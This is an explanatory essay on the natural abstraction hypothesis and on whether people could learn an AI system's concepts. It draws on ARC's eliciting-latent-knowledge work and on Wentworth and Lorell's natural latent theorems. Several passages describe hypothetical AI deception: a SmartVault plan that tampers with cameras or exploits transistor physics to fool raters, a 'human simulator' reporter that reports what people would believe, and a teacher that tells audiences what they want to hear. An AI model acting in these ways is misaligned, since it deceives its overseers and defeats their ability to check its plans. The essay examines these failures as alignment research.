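# The natural abstraction hypothesis as a reason to expect that people can learn AI concepts

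## The argument from shared concepts to teachable ones

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that there are compact summaries of the world that many kinds of learner, human or artificial, come to use as concepts. A concept here is a reusable unit of knowledge, such as "wheel" or "infection", that helps its holder predict or act in many situations. A memory of one particular wheel is not a concept in this sense. The hypothesis comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. It matters there because people may have to approve or reject an AI system's plan when its merits depend on a concept none of them has.

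Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate this problem with a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). An AI system operates the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that holds a diamond. The system searches over long sequences of actions and predicts what the security camera would show after each one, and a person rates the predicted footage. Some sequences are simple enough for the person to follow, but the person has to judge many others from the footage alone. Among those, a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera would rate as well as one that keeps the diamond safe.

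In a harder version, the plan exploits a fact about transistors to corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless, through physical principles that people don't understand. Listing every step of the plan would not help here, because people would see nothing wrong with the step that corrupts the memory.

Christiano and colleagues want to train the system to answer plain questions truthfully ("Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"). Another approach is to teach the person the physics she is missing, so that she can judge the plan herself instead of relying on the system's answers. The natural abstraction hypothesis is one reason to think she could learn it.

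### What the hypothesis claims

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, proposed that most of the high-level concepts people use are "natural", meaning that the physical world contains subsystems for which a fairly short summary holds all the information that is relevant far away from them, and that these subsystems are the objects and categories people recognise. If so, a wide range of learning systems should learn similar concepts from the same world. Wentworth presented this mainly as an empirical claim that still needed testing.

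A water bottle contains on the order of 10^24 particles. In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth pointed out that about six numbers summarise its position (three for its location and three for its orientation), and a few more cover the lid. Somebody across the room who wonders whether the bottle will fall off the table needs those few numbers. The motion of any particular molecule would be of no use to her, a robot or a Martian. AISafety.info, a site with introductory articles on AI safety, counts causal and conceptual separation as being "far away", as well as physical distance.

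A concept can be natural without everybody having it. For example, people who have never left a tropical island may have no concept of snow. The 2021 statement is about concepts that people already use. It gives a reason to expect that an AI system will also have something like "tree", but it doesn't imply that people already have every natural concept. A system that learned from far more data than any person encounters could have found some that people missed.

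AISafety.info draws the much stronger conclusion that, if the hypothesis is true, a very powerful AI will do all its thinking in concepts that people can understand. That may be right, but reaching it from the hypothesis takes several further steps, each of which could fail.

### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument from the structure of the world to a person who can judge the plan goes like this:

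1. The world has compact summaries. For most systems, a short description carries everything that matters elsewhere.
2. Diverse learners find these summaries and use them as concepts, even when their designs and their experience differ.
3. The extra concepts of a superhuman system, meaning those it has and people lack, are also summaries of this kind.
4. A person can acquire such a concept.
5. What the person acquires is enough to judge the plan.

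Wentworth's 2021 statement of the natural abstraction hypothesis covers premises 1 and 2, and the rest of the argument extends it. Writers use the hypothesis's name loosely, but *Natural Abstractions*, a critique of Wentworth's research programme, uses it only for the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions.

Premise 3 is probably the most contentious. A system might out-predict people because it has found a regularity in the world that they overlooked, as the islanders overlooked snow, or because it has accumulated an enormous number of shortcuts that happen to fit its training data but summarise nothing in particular. The hypothesis covers the regularity but has little bearing on the shortcuts. Christiano and colleagues say they are by far most worried about "messy" mismatches, which nobody could cleanly describe as higher- or lower-level abstractions and which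 a person might not recognise as abstractions at all.

The problem with premise 4 is the word "compact", which in the hypothesis means small relative to the system being summarised. A summary can be a billion times smaller than that system and still be much too large for a person to learn. Even a concept that people could learn might go untaught because nobody paid to train a model that could explain it. Christiano and colleagues think it very plausible that a future model that can break down and explain why a given protein folds as it does would cost significantly more to train than one that predicts how proteins fold.

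Premise 5 is easy to overlook. Even if the teaching goes perfectly and people learn the AI system's entire predictive model, that model may have no component that stands for "diamond" or "robber", as Christiano and colleagues point out. They compare the situation to receiving the code of our universe from aliens who run it as a simulation. People could run the code and watch themselves on the screen, but they would still have to work out which parts of it correspond to the things they care about. Christiano and colleagues have some hope that the right correspondence would be obvious once somebody found it. But a person who has learned the transistor trick and can't connect it to where the diamond is doesn't know enough to approve the plan.

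Premises 4 and 5 are enough for the conclusion by themselves, and premises 1 to 3 are a reason to expect premise 4. So somebody who rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis can still think, on other grounds, that people could learn an AI system's concepts. It is also consistent to accept Wentworth's 2021 statement of the hypothesis and doubt that the person in front of the SmartVault will ever understand what she is signing.

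### Looking for concepts inside a network

Testing any of this means looking for concepts inside AI systems. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic. A photograph, for example, enters the network as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives, applies a nonlinear function, and passes a new list to the next layer. Training adjusts the multipliers, of which there may be billions, until the final output is good, but nobody decides in advance what the intermediate lists should mean.

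The numbers in those lists are the network's activations, and the pattern of activations that an input produces is the network's **representation** of that input. In brains, a representation is a pattern of neural activity. If a layer has a thousand activations, each representation is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and we can compare inputs by how close their points are. A **feature** is one property that a representation encodes, often as a direction in that space. For example, the further a photograph's representation lies along the direction for roundness, the more strongly the network detects roundness in the photograph.

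A **linear probe** is a simple classifier that tests whether a network's activations encode a given concept. To look for "wheel", a researcher runs thousands of photographs through the network, half of them showing wheels, and records the activations h for each. She then fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for the photographs with wheels and negative for the rest. Finally, she tests the formula on photographs she didn't use for the fitting. If it sorts those correctly, the activations encode the difference between wheels and other things in a form that is easy to read off.

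The probe doesn't show whether the network uses that difference. A probe of this sort can also find only concepts that the researcher already has, because somebody had to label the photographs. This limit bears directly on premise 3.

In AI research, an **ontology** is the whole set of concepts in which an agent models the world, though philosophers also use the word for the study of what exists. *Asking without Telling* (2020) applies the AI sense of the term to language models. It tries to avoid the problem with labels by extracting categories from a model's representations before comparing them with established ones. Two agents looking at the same scene can have drastically different ontologies. In one example from Christiano and colleagues, people think in terms of rigid bodies and fluids, while the AI system represents only atoms and empty space.

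### Similar, translatable, teachable

The argument from "the AI represents the world much as we do" to "we could learn its concepts" involves three separate claims.

Two systems have similar representations if, when both are shown the same ten thousand photographs, pairs of photographs that lie close together in one system's space also lie close together in the other's. This describes similarity across inputs in general, so two systems can score very well on it and still differ on the one rare concept that a plan depends on.

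A stronger claim is that one system's concept is translatable into the other's. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give this an exact meaning. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a model of the same environment. The models make the same predictions about certain observable things, but they may explain those things through different latents, a latent being a variable that nobody observes and that a model uses to explain what people do observe. Write Λ_A for Alice's latent and Λ_B for Bob's. Alice's latent is translatable if it is a function of Bob's:

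Λ_A = f(Λ_B)

The value of Bob's latent determines the value of Alice's. In practice one would accept an approximation, H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε, which means that knowing Bob's latent leaves at most a small uncertainty ε about Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell also prove which latents are guaranteed to be translatable, and call these natural latents.

People lose track of which way a translation between AI and human concepts runs. In another example from Christiano and colleagues, the AI system keeps a record of what is at every point (x, y, z) in space, while the person thinks only of whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The coordinates determine which of these categories applies, but a vast number of different arrangements fit each category. ARC describes the core difficulty of its problem as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.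 In that problem, the person already has the concept "diamond in the room" and wants the system to report whether the diamond is there. With the transistor trick, the AI has the concept, and the question is whether anything in the person's model of the world determines it.

The argument also depends on people being able to learn the concepts. A concept is teachable if a person can, with feasible effort, learn it well enough to apply it to new cases. Reciting a definition or knowing a name for the concept is not enough. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) stress that being able to refer to a concept does not mean that one understands it. They borrow from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky the idea of a zone between what a learner can do alone and what she can do with help, and they expect teaching to work best inside that zone. How much help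 is feasible depends partly on how much information teacher and learner can exchange. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is about what kinds of structure agents can reproduce in one another with minimal communication when their experiences overlap, which is a fair way to think about how much communication a lesson requires.

A concept can be translatable and still unteachable, because a function from the person's concepts to the machine's might exist but be infeasible to compute. For example, the product of two prime numbers determines the two primes, but when the primes are hundreds of digits long, no known method can recover them on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. A concept can also be teachable without being translatable. The islander's existing concepts need not determine "snow", but she can learn it within hours if someone takes her up a mountain in winter. A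 high similarity score establishes neither translatability nor teachability.

### Three positions

Wentworth and Lorell hold that the world itself largely determines which concepts a capable learner ends up with, so an AI system's concepts will mostly be ones that people share or could come to share. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, expects AI systems to think in concepts too alien to translate into anything a person could follow. Hewitt and colleagues assume that people and machines already have different concepts, and they expect the difference to grow as machines improve. They still think people can learn some of the machines' concepts with the help of newly coined words, much as chess grandmasters learned from the program AlphaZero.

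Wentworth and Yudkowsky disagree about premise 3, if not an earlier one. Hewitt and colleagues could accept Yudkowsky's position on premise 3 and still defend premise 4.

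## The case that the world itself fixes which concepts are learned

Two agents can make identical predictions about the world and explain them with completely different theories, a problem associated with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Wentworth and Lorell accept this but point out that people seem to get around the problem all the time. A baby can learn a new word from a handful of examples, far too few to single out one meaning from everything the word could refer to. The baby must therefore do nearly all the work of finding plausible meanings before hearing the word. Wentworth tries to work out mathematically which candidate meanings the world itself makes stand out.

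### Information that survives at a distance

Wentworth's early answer was that the candidates are whatever information survives far from its source. *The Telephone Theorem* models the world as a game of Telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line and errors accumulate. The players are successive layers of the physical world, such as the layers of air between a toaster and a thermometer across the kitchen. Information about the toaster can reach each layer only through the one before, so no layer can hold more of it than the previous layer did.

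An amount that never rises and can't fall below zero must eventually level off. According to the theorem, whatever information is left after a long enough chain is carried by quantities that each layer passes on exactly, and everything else is lost. Suppose the message is a single yes or no, and each player mishears it 1% of the time. After one whisper, the message carries about 0.92 bits of information about the original (one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely). After a hundred whispers, about 0.013 bits remain. By contrast, the total energy of the gas in a sealed, insulated box stays the same however often the molecules collide, so it can still be measured long after the collisions have scrambled the molecules' positions.

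A learner at a distance therefore has fairly few things worth learning, as with the water bottle seen from across the room. But the Telephone Theorem alone doesn't guarantee that any interesting information survives. It also describes only the limit of an infinitely long chain, and someone has to choose the layers. The 2025 theorems need only two parts of the world instead of a chain.

### Mediation and redundancy

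Call the two parts X_1 and X_2. They could be two chunks of gas at opposite ends of a container, with each variable standing for the full microscopic state of its chunk. The two states are related, since a hot chunk at one end makes a hot chunk at the other end more likely, and a good model should explain the relation. A latent Λ **mediates** between the chunks if they are independent once you know its value:

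P(X_1, X_2 | Λ) = P(X_1 | Λ) · P(X_2 | Λ)

Temperature does this. If you don't know the temperature, you can learn a good deal about the right-hand chunk by measuring the left-hand one. Once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing more about the right-hand chunk from the exact positions of the molecules on the left, because chaotic motion has destroyed any more detailed correlation between the two.

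A latent is **redundant** if you can work it out from either part alone:

Λ = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)

Temperature passes this test as well, because a thermometer at either end gives practically the same reading.

A latent that meets both conditions is a **natural latent**. Many latents meet only one. The colour of a bike is redundant across small patches of a photograph of the bike, but the patches may also share the same lighting, so the colour alone doesn't mediate between them. Temperature together with the position of one molecule on the left mediates between the chunks of gas, but nobody could recover that position from the right-hand chunk.

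Real cases meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell define an error for each condition. The mediation error, ε_med, is the number of bits of dependence between X_1 and X_2 that remain once you know Λ. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the largest uncertainty about Λ that remains when you know only one part, so H(Λ | X_i) ≤ ε_red.

### Why natural latents translate

The first theorem is that a mediator determines every redundant latent. Suppose Λ mediates between X_1 and X_2, and Λ′ is redundant. One person computes Λ′ from X_1 and another computes it from X_2, and they always get the same answer. But given Λ, the two parts are independent, so the two answers must be independent as well. Independent answers can agree every time only if there is just one answer to give. Knowing Λ therefore leaves a single possible value for Λ′. In the approximate case the theorem becomes

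H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

The second theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X_1 and X_2, and that each agent's latent mediates between these variables. Alice can then be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

One half follows from the first theorem, because a natural latent is redundant and Bob's latent is a mediator, so Bob's determines Alice's. For the other half, suppose Bob uses X_1 as his latent. X_1 qualifies as a mediator because once you know X_1, learning X_2 adds no information about it. If Alice's latent is a function of any latent Bob could choose, it must be a function of X_1. Bob could also have chosen X_2, so Alice's latent must be a function of X_2 as well, which makes it redundant.

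If Alice and Bob both use natural latents over the same two parts, each latent determines the other, so the agents have the same concept under two names. Alice can check whether her latent is natural without knowing anything about Bob. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this check to protect their work against future scientific revolutions. If a theory predicts two parts of the world correctly and its latent is natural over them, any later theory that fully explains how those parts interact must contain enough information to recover that latent.

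Wentworth and Lorell give an informal argument, not a proof, that systems will tend to learn natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, since every other mediator contains at least as much information. A system that can carry forward only limited information for its predictions should therefore tend to keep the natural latent and discard the rest. The natural latent is also the largest redundant latent, so a system that must keep working when any one input fails has a reason to track it. I find both parts of the argument plausible for brains and neural networks, but they describe pressures on a learner, which a strong enough opposing pressure could outweigh.

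### A worked case: the majority of a thousand coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example of the first theorem, using a coin of unknown bias. Carol thinks every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes whether most flips came up heads, then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates between them exactly and ε_med is zero. The first batch's majority is nearly redundant, because Carol can determine it with certainty from the first batch, and the second batch almost always has the same majority unless the coin is close to fair. Averaged over all possible biases, the second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority.

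A rough check gives much the same figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03. Only coins that close to fair leave real doubt about the majority, and they make up about 6% of the possibilities. The doubt for those coins is roughly one bit, and 6% of one bit is 0.06.

By the theorem, the bias determines the majority to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. A direct calculation puts the remaining uncertainty at about 0.04 bits, so the bound is loose but still useful. The small failure of redundancy led to only a slight error in translating the bias into the majority.

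### A case with no natural latent

Suppose two fair bits agree 75% of the time. Then both are 0 with probability 3/8, both are 1 with probability 3/8, and each of the two mismatches has probability 1/8.

An exact natural latent would need functions with f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2) every time. All four combinations of the two bits occur, so f_1(0) must equal both f_2(0) and f_2(1), and so must f_1(1). The latent can therefore only be a constant, which carries no information and so can't explain why the bits tend to agree.

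Alice could use X_1 as her latent and Bob could use X_2. Both latents mediate perfectly, and the two agents make identical predictions about the bits. But knowing one latent still leaves about 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the other, out of a possible 1. A third agent might explain the same bits with a hidden switch that each bit copies correctly about 85% of the time. This also fits the data exactly, but knowing either bit leaves about 0.60 bits of uncertainty about the switch's state.

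With more evidence, the hidden switch would be very nearly a natural latent. If X_1 and X_2 were each a batch of a thousand bits that independently copied the same switch, either batch would reveal its state almost perfectly. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations like this in general. For 1,000 rolls of a biased die, they get much better error bounds by comparing the first 500 rolls with the last 500 than by treating every roll separately. So the world fixes a concept firmly when there is plenty of evidence for it in more than one place, but when the evidence is thin, equally good predictors can use different concepts.

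### What the theorems offer a teacher

When this is applied to teaching, an AI system takes Alice's place and a person takes Bob's. Suppose a disease that no doctor has identified leaves one distinctive pattern in a blood test and another in a scan, and nothing else connects the two tests. An AI system trained on millions of records has learned this. For that system, the presence of the disease is a natural latent, because either test reveals it and it explains everything the tests have in common.

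A doctor who has never noticed the connection treats the tests as unrelated. Her model has no dependence to explain, so it needs no latent variable, and nothing in it determines who has the disease. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes that both agents make the same predictions about the observables, and the doctor and the AI system disagree about how often the two patterns occur together.

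The assumption fails in the cases that matter most here. A system is superhuman partly because it predicts some things better than people do, and the concepts most worth teaching are probably the ones behind those predictions. Where the assumption holds, the person's own model already determines the system's concept. Someone may still have to find the function that connects the model to the concept and name the result, but the person has nothing new to learn about how those two parts of the world are related.

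The theorems look more useful in the opposite direction. If a person's concept of "diamond" is a natural latent over ordinary observations that she and the AI system predict equally well, the system's latents must determine it. That would help get the system to report on things people already understand, which is the problem ARC set out to solve.

An obvious way to fix the teaching is to show the doctor data until her predictions match. She goes through thousands of patient records and comes to expect the two patterns together. She now has a dependence between them to explain, and whatever fully explains it will determine whether the disease is present. The teacher doesn't have to copy the AI system's internal representation into her head, because any way of reaching the right predictions will do.

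But the theorem applies only once the person's predictions match the machine's, and matching them is most of the learning. That is easy enough when the observables are two patterns that go together. If they were the folded shapes of thousands of proteins, she would have to match predictions that she can't currently make without the machine. Premise 4 was supposed to establish whether she could ever do that. Each bit of dependence that she notices but can't explain also adds a bit to the error.

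She could also satisfy the theorem without gaining much understanding. The rule "When the blood test looks odd, the scan will too" uses the blood test itself as the mediator. The blood test determines who has the disease, but a doctor who knows only this rule might not suspect that there is a disease, and she would struggle to judge a plan for treating it.

Rare concepts cause a further problem because the approximate theorem averages errors over all cases. Suppose one patient in 100,000 has the disease. A doctor who ignores the connection between the tests then predicts only about 0.0002 bits per patient worse than the AI system. Her uncertainty about who has the disease is also about 0.0002 bits per patient, so by the theorem's standard she very nearly has the concept, even though she will miss every case. A plan that exploits an obscure fact about transistors could easily depend on something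 this rare.

Near-agreement can cause even bigger problems. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell themselves examine what happens when the two agents' predictions are only approximately the same. For example, Alice might believe that two files, each a million random bits long, are unrelated, while Bob allows a one-in-a-thousand chance that one is a copy of the other. If the files are unrelated, Bob's predictions are only about 0.0014 bits worse than Alice's. But Alice needs no latent, while Bob needs one for the copied content, which carries about 1,000 bits on average in his model.

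In the discussion of *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a reader questioned whether agents trained on somewhat different real data would differ in this awkward way. Perhaps they usually wouldn't, but a teacher who relied on that would be assuming something about real data that the theorem doesn't establish.

### The 2023 critique and the replies

Leon Lang, Erik Jenner and Lawrence Chan published *Natural Abstractions* two years before these theorems, and some of their objections hold up better than others. One was that the theory covers information but ignores how a learner encodes it. For example, information can be scrambled in a way that is easy to perform but infeasible to undo, which raises the same problem as the product of two huge primes. Wentworth agreed completely and said that this had become his main line of work. The objection stands because the 2025 theorems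 still cover only information.

They also objected that the definitions depend on how one divides the world into variables. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of some point. If the variables are the two positions, the side is redundant, because either position reveals it. But a physicist could just as well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and then the side is no longer redundant.

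Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours dividing the world into local patches of space and time. An agent's senses don't deliver variables that mix the states of five distant places. One of the critics answered that it seems reasonable to describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, and that many small local changes of description can add up to one that isn't local. The 2025 paper assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide their observations into X_1 and X_2. That assumption seems safe enough for a person and a robot in the same room, but less obviously so for a system trained on genomes or share prices, where nobody knows in advance which divisions matter.

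The objection about infinite limits is now much weaker. Lang, Jenner and Chan pointed out that a gear's rotation matters to somebody a few feet away but is irrelevant noise in another galaxy, so a theorem about infinite distance would leave out most concepts that people care about. Wentworth also agreed with this, and later admitted that the finite case was harder than he had expected. The 2025 theorems cover finite systems, with explicit errors, as the coin example shows.

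In 2023 no result showed that learners of any broad class would converge on the same abstractions, that the surviving information is small, or that it comes in separate pieces such as "rotation" and "temperature". Wentworth had called the smallness claim "basically proven", but in his reply to the critics he conceded that he had been overexcited. He had also hoped to show that the details an abstraction leaves out follow a simple family of probability distributions, but he told the critics that his proof was wrong and that he now thought the claim itself was 80% likely to be false.

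Lang, Jenner and Chan thought that intuition and examples gave substantial evidence for many of the hypothesis's main claims, but they advised readers not to count the theorems as significant further evidence. Even after 2025, that advice seems right for the claim that different learners converge, which the new theorems don't address.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, makes progress on the separate pieces. Abram Demski explains it in a review, *Condensation* (2025), with the example of an information desk. Each visitor asks one or more questions from a known list. The clerk has a shelf of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The aim is to write the notebooks so that the clerk carries as little text as possible.

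Ordinary compression would do badly at this, because it puts everything into one dense file that the clerk would have to fetch for every visitor. Writing a self-contained notebook for each question would repeat material. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both need differential equations, so a visitor who asks about both would get that material twice. A separate notebook for differential equations, with both tags, avoids this. The need to save text therefore produces a library of reusable notebooks, which are called latents in the mathematical version.

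For any set of questions, the clerk must fetch at least as much information as the answers contain. A condensation is perfect if the clerk never has to fetch more than this minimum, whatever the set. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (2026) gives the conditions under which a perfect condensation exists. One condition, closely related to redundancy, is that each latent can be read off from any single variable it contributes to. The summary also shows that natural latents are a special case, in which the condensation has one shared notebook and nothing between that notebook and the individual answers.

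Eisenstat proved that two perfect condensations of the same variables must correspond, and that approximately perfect ones must approximately correspond. The correspondence is between bundles, each made up of a latent and all the more general latents above it, and each agent's bundle determines the other's. This fits teaching fairly well, since a student given the notebook on fluid mechanics without the one on differential equations may not be able to read it. A lesson therefore has to include any more general concepts the student lacks. Condensation also allows latents that can't be defined in terms of the original variables, so in this respect it leaves room for new concepts.

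It doesn't remove the main difficulty for the teacher, though. Both agents have to condense the same variables with the same probabilities, so the theorem again doesn't cover a person who predicts worse than the AI system. And perfect condensation isn't always possible, even approximately. One example is two fair coins and a third variable that records whether they match. Any two of the three are independent, so no pair has anything in common to put in a shared notebook, yet any two together determine the third.

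Demski adds that the theory ignores limits on computation, since the clerk can follow any instructions instantly, and that the rules about tags seem artificial even though the results depend on them. He also reports that Eisenstat considers Wentworth's approach too objective. Eisenstat wants to explain how agents come to share concepts without assuming there is one correct way to represent the world. But Demski points out that in the mathematics so far, there is a correct set of latents when the theory's conditions hold.

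### How confident Wentworth is

Wentworth gave a probability of about 70% that two claims are both true, that the natural abstraction hypothesis holds and that the things people care about are natural abstractions. A summary of his work had reported the 70% as his probability that a broad class of systems trained to predict would end up with a simple representation of human values. By the time he corrected the summary, he would have said at least 85%.

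He was less sure that human values are themselves a natural abstraction, partly because values differ so much between distant cultures. People might all have the concept of liberty, for instance, but disagree about how much of it to trade for safety.

Both figures concern concepts that people already have. Wentworth has also said he expects AI systems to use some concepts unfamiliar to people, but that people could learn to use most of them, as the islanders could learn the concept of snow. He gave no probability for this, and he made an exception for systems with so much hardware that their abstractions can't fit in a human brain.

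## The case that a superhuman system will think in alien concepts

Wentworth gives perhaps a 10–20% chance to the opposing view, that a powerful system's concepts will be alien where it matters. The case for that view starts with Quine, who argued that people's outward behaviour leaves much undetermined about their concepts.

### Quine's rabbit and oxen

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagines a linguist translating an unknown language using only what its speakers say and when they say it. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "a stage in the life of a rabbit" and "rabbit parts that are still joined together" would fit the same occasions. She could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but she must first decide which local phrase means "the same", and any of the three translations can be made to fit the speakers' answers by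 translating that phrase differently.

Bostrom's *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* states the general thesis that two translation manuals could both fit all the empirical facts and still translate the same sentences in radically different ways. *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) gives an example from Japanese, in which a speaker says "five oxen" by combining a numeral, a classifier for animals and a noun. On one account, the classifier goes with the numeral and the noun means "ox". On the other, the noun means something like "cattle" and the classifier works like "head" in "five head of cattle". Both accounts translate the whole phrase correctly, and Quine held that neither is right or wrong.

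Quine also argued that if we subtract from a person's view of the world all the cues she has received from it, what remains is her own contribution, which she could revise and still fit the data. He called this freedom her "conceptual sovereignty". An AI system has the same freedom and need not use it the way people do.

This result is too weak to support the alien view, because Quine's linguist has too many good translations and the fear about AI systems is that people will have none. A different internal structure also needn't be hard to learn. Newton's laws predict the path of a thrown ball from the forces at each moment, while the principle of least action finds the same path by comparing whole trajectories, and physics students learn both. Bostrom argues that indeterminacy is a matter of degree and probably not very high. Quine's argument does imply that equal predictions alone don't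 guarantee equal concepts, which is why Wentworth and Lorell needed the extra conditions of a natural latent to restore that guarantee.

### What Yudkowsky expects

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky claims that an AI is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". His example was GPT-3, a language model from 2020. He believed its thoughts would very probably still be alien even if people could decode the numbers that represent them.

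He gives little direct argument for this, but he gives some in the entry just before it. Text records only the surface of human thought, and no dataset contains the thinking underneath. A system that learns to predict human text therefore has to develop its own mechanisms for producing the words. If it becomes good enough, it will contain something that figures people out, which is different from thinking as they do.

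In another entry, Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on laws of physics they don't know. This is a good argument against approving a plan just because one has read it, but a rather weak argument for alien concepts. The regularity they were missing is a compact fact about the world, and teenagers now learn it at school. Yudkowsky himself says that none of the difficulties on his list is impossible in principle, given a hundred years and unlimited retries, but that people won't get either.

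In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) looked for one small difference in belief that would account for many of his other disagreements with Yudkowsky. His best guess was that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. When Wentworth supposes that the hypothesis is false, he arrives at Yudkowsky's conclusions. Instructions would lose their meaning inside the system, and attempts to read its internals would yield weak correlations that break in new situations. A 99% chance of doom would then seem reasonable to him.

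In the most extreme version, the translation of a human concept into the system's own concepts is too long to fit in the system. In Wentworth's more realistic version, the translation exists but is very long, so people would need great precision to convey the concept. Length would be at least as much of a problem when the system teaches its concepts to people, who have far less capacity to hold them.

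Yudkowsky's reply in the comments was milder than *AGI Ruin*. He wouldn't be surprised if an AI system had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects less overlap between human and AI concepts about what one can do with things, and much less in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals. His main example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand". A system with no experience of effort might instead sort problems by how well seven kinds of method work on them, though he allowed that people might still find a mapping from those categories to the human notion. Another commenter gave "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as examples of concepts that are not reflective.

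Wentworth answered about a year and a half later, in the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. He thought it was obvious that an AI system wouldn't apply "easy to understand" to its own thinking as people do. But he thought "easy for a human to understand" might be a natural concept for anything that has to predict humans, although he wasn't confident of this. An AI teacher needs that concept, and can have it without sharing the human experience of effort.

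If Yudkowsky's gradation is right, the physics behind the transistor attack on the SmartVault is among the things people could most easily learn. The trick of using that physics to corrupt a memory chip is a concept about action, and he expects less overlap between human and AI concepts of that kind. So a person might learn the science behind a plan and still not see how the plan uses it.

Another commenter argued that human concepts come with a certain amount of prediction error, and that a system that predicts with much less error may have to use different concepts. Perhaps every set of concepts that is accurate enough is very different from ours, either because it is simple but unfamiliar or because it is hugely complex. Powerful AI systems might then share similar concepts that all differ from ours, so agreement among them would not show that their concepts are close to human ones.

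The history of physics contains only theories that people managed to find, so we can't use it to judge how much accuracy is available beyond them. This limits the support that believers in natural abstraction can draw from general relativity, which predicts better than Newton's theory of gravity and replaces its central concept, a force acting at a distance, with curved spacetime. They can point out that Newton's theory survives as an approximation for weak gravity and low speeds, and that people can learn general relativity.

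### Translating an answer or predicting one

Christiano and colleagues explain why talking to an alien system might not easily expose it. They add a second output, the reporter, to the SmartVault's predictor to answer questions in English. People train the reporter on scenes simple enough that they are sure of the answers, and hope it will remain truthful about other scenes.

For simplicity, suppose that the predictor and the person each model the vault as a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Their variables differ, which Christiano and colleagues call an ontology mismatch. Training could produce either of two different reporters. A *direct translator* computes the person's variables, such as where the diamond is, from the predictor's variables. A *human simulator* uses the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would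 believe, and reports that belief.

The two reporters give the same answers on every training scene, so training doesn't favor either one. If the labelers make a mistake, the simulator scores better because it makes the same mistake. Once a plan fakes the camera image well enough, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

One of several repairs that Christiano and colleagues try is to have a human operator run the vault, try to fool other people, and label the results herself. Suppose a person could think of a hundred software vulnerabilities. The operator exploits number 9 while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates the observer now gets the answer wrong, and training penalises it. But a reporter that simulates someone who checks all hundred will pass, and it will still miss an attack that relies on physics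 no person knows.

They also consider penalising complicated reporters. A translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, while a simulator needs the entire human model, so the penalty ought to favour the translator. Write H for the length of the shortest simulator and T(n) for the length of the shortest translator for a predictor with n variables. H depends only on the human model and stays fixed as the predictor grows. T(n) can keep growing, with no obvious upper bound, and as soon as

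T(n) > H

the penalty favours the simulator.

The natural abstraction hypothesis is a reason to expect T(n) to stay small. If "diamond" is a compact summary that the predictor also uses, the translator can more or less look it up. If the predictor has nothing like it, the definition could be enormous. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a system that makes long-range forecasts from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without reference to what individual people believe or want. It would still predict well what those people say, which is all the simulator requires.

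These are worst cases by design, because Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they can describe one coherent situation in which it fails, however unlikely. They think language models might mostly use the same concepts as people, and they were unsure whether ontology mismatch made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of their problem.

In the discussion under Wentworth's post, the extreme case is a system that models everything as quantum fields. People exist in its model only as patterns in the fields. It could pass a physics exam by predicting which answers the grader will mark as correct, without using any concepts from the syllabus. One reader objected that a system with no concepts in common with ours couldn't understand our books or equations, so it would have to redo science from scratch, slowly. That seems a fair objection to a system whose concepts are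 all alien, but it is weaker against one that learned ordinary concepts from human books and added strange ones of its own.

### A teacher that tells people what they expect to hear

The same ambiguity affects an AI system that teaches. Suppose people train it by rating its explanations and testing students on material the examiners already understand. This could produce a teacher that conveys the concepts behind its own predictions, or one that gives whichever explanation it predicts its audience will find most convincing. Both would get excellent ratings for lessons on evaporation or compound interest. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* has an imaginary dialogue in which somebody asks a model of the second kind for a superintelligent insight and is delighted to hear that all problems are the fault of his outgroup.

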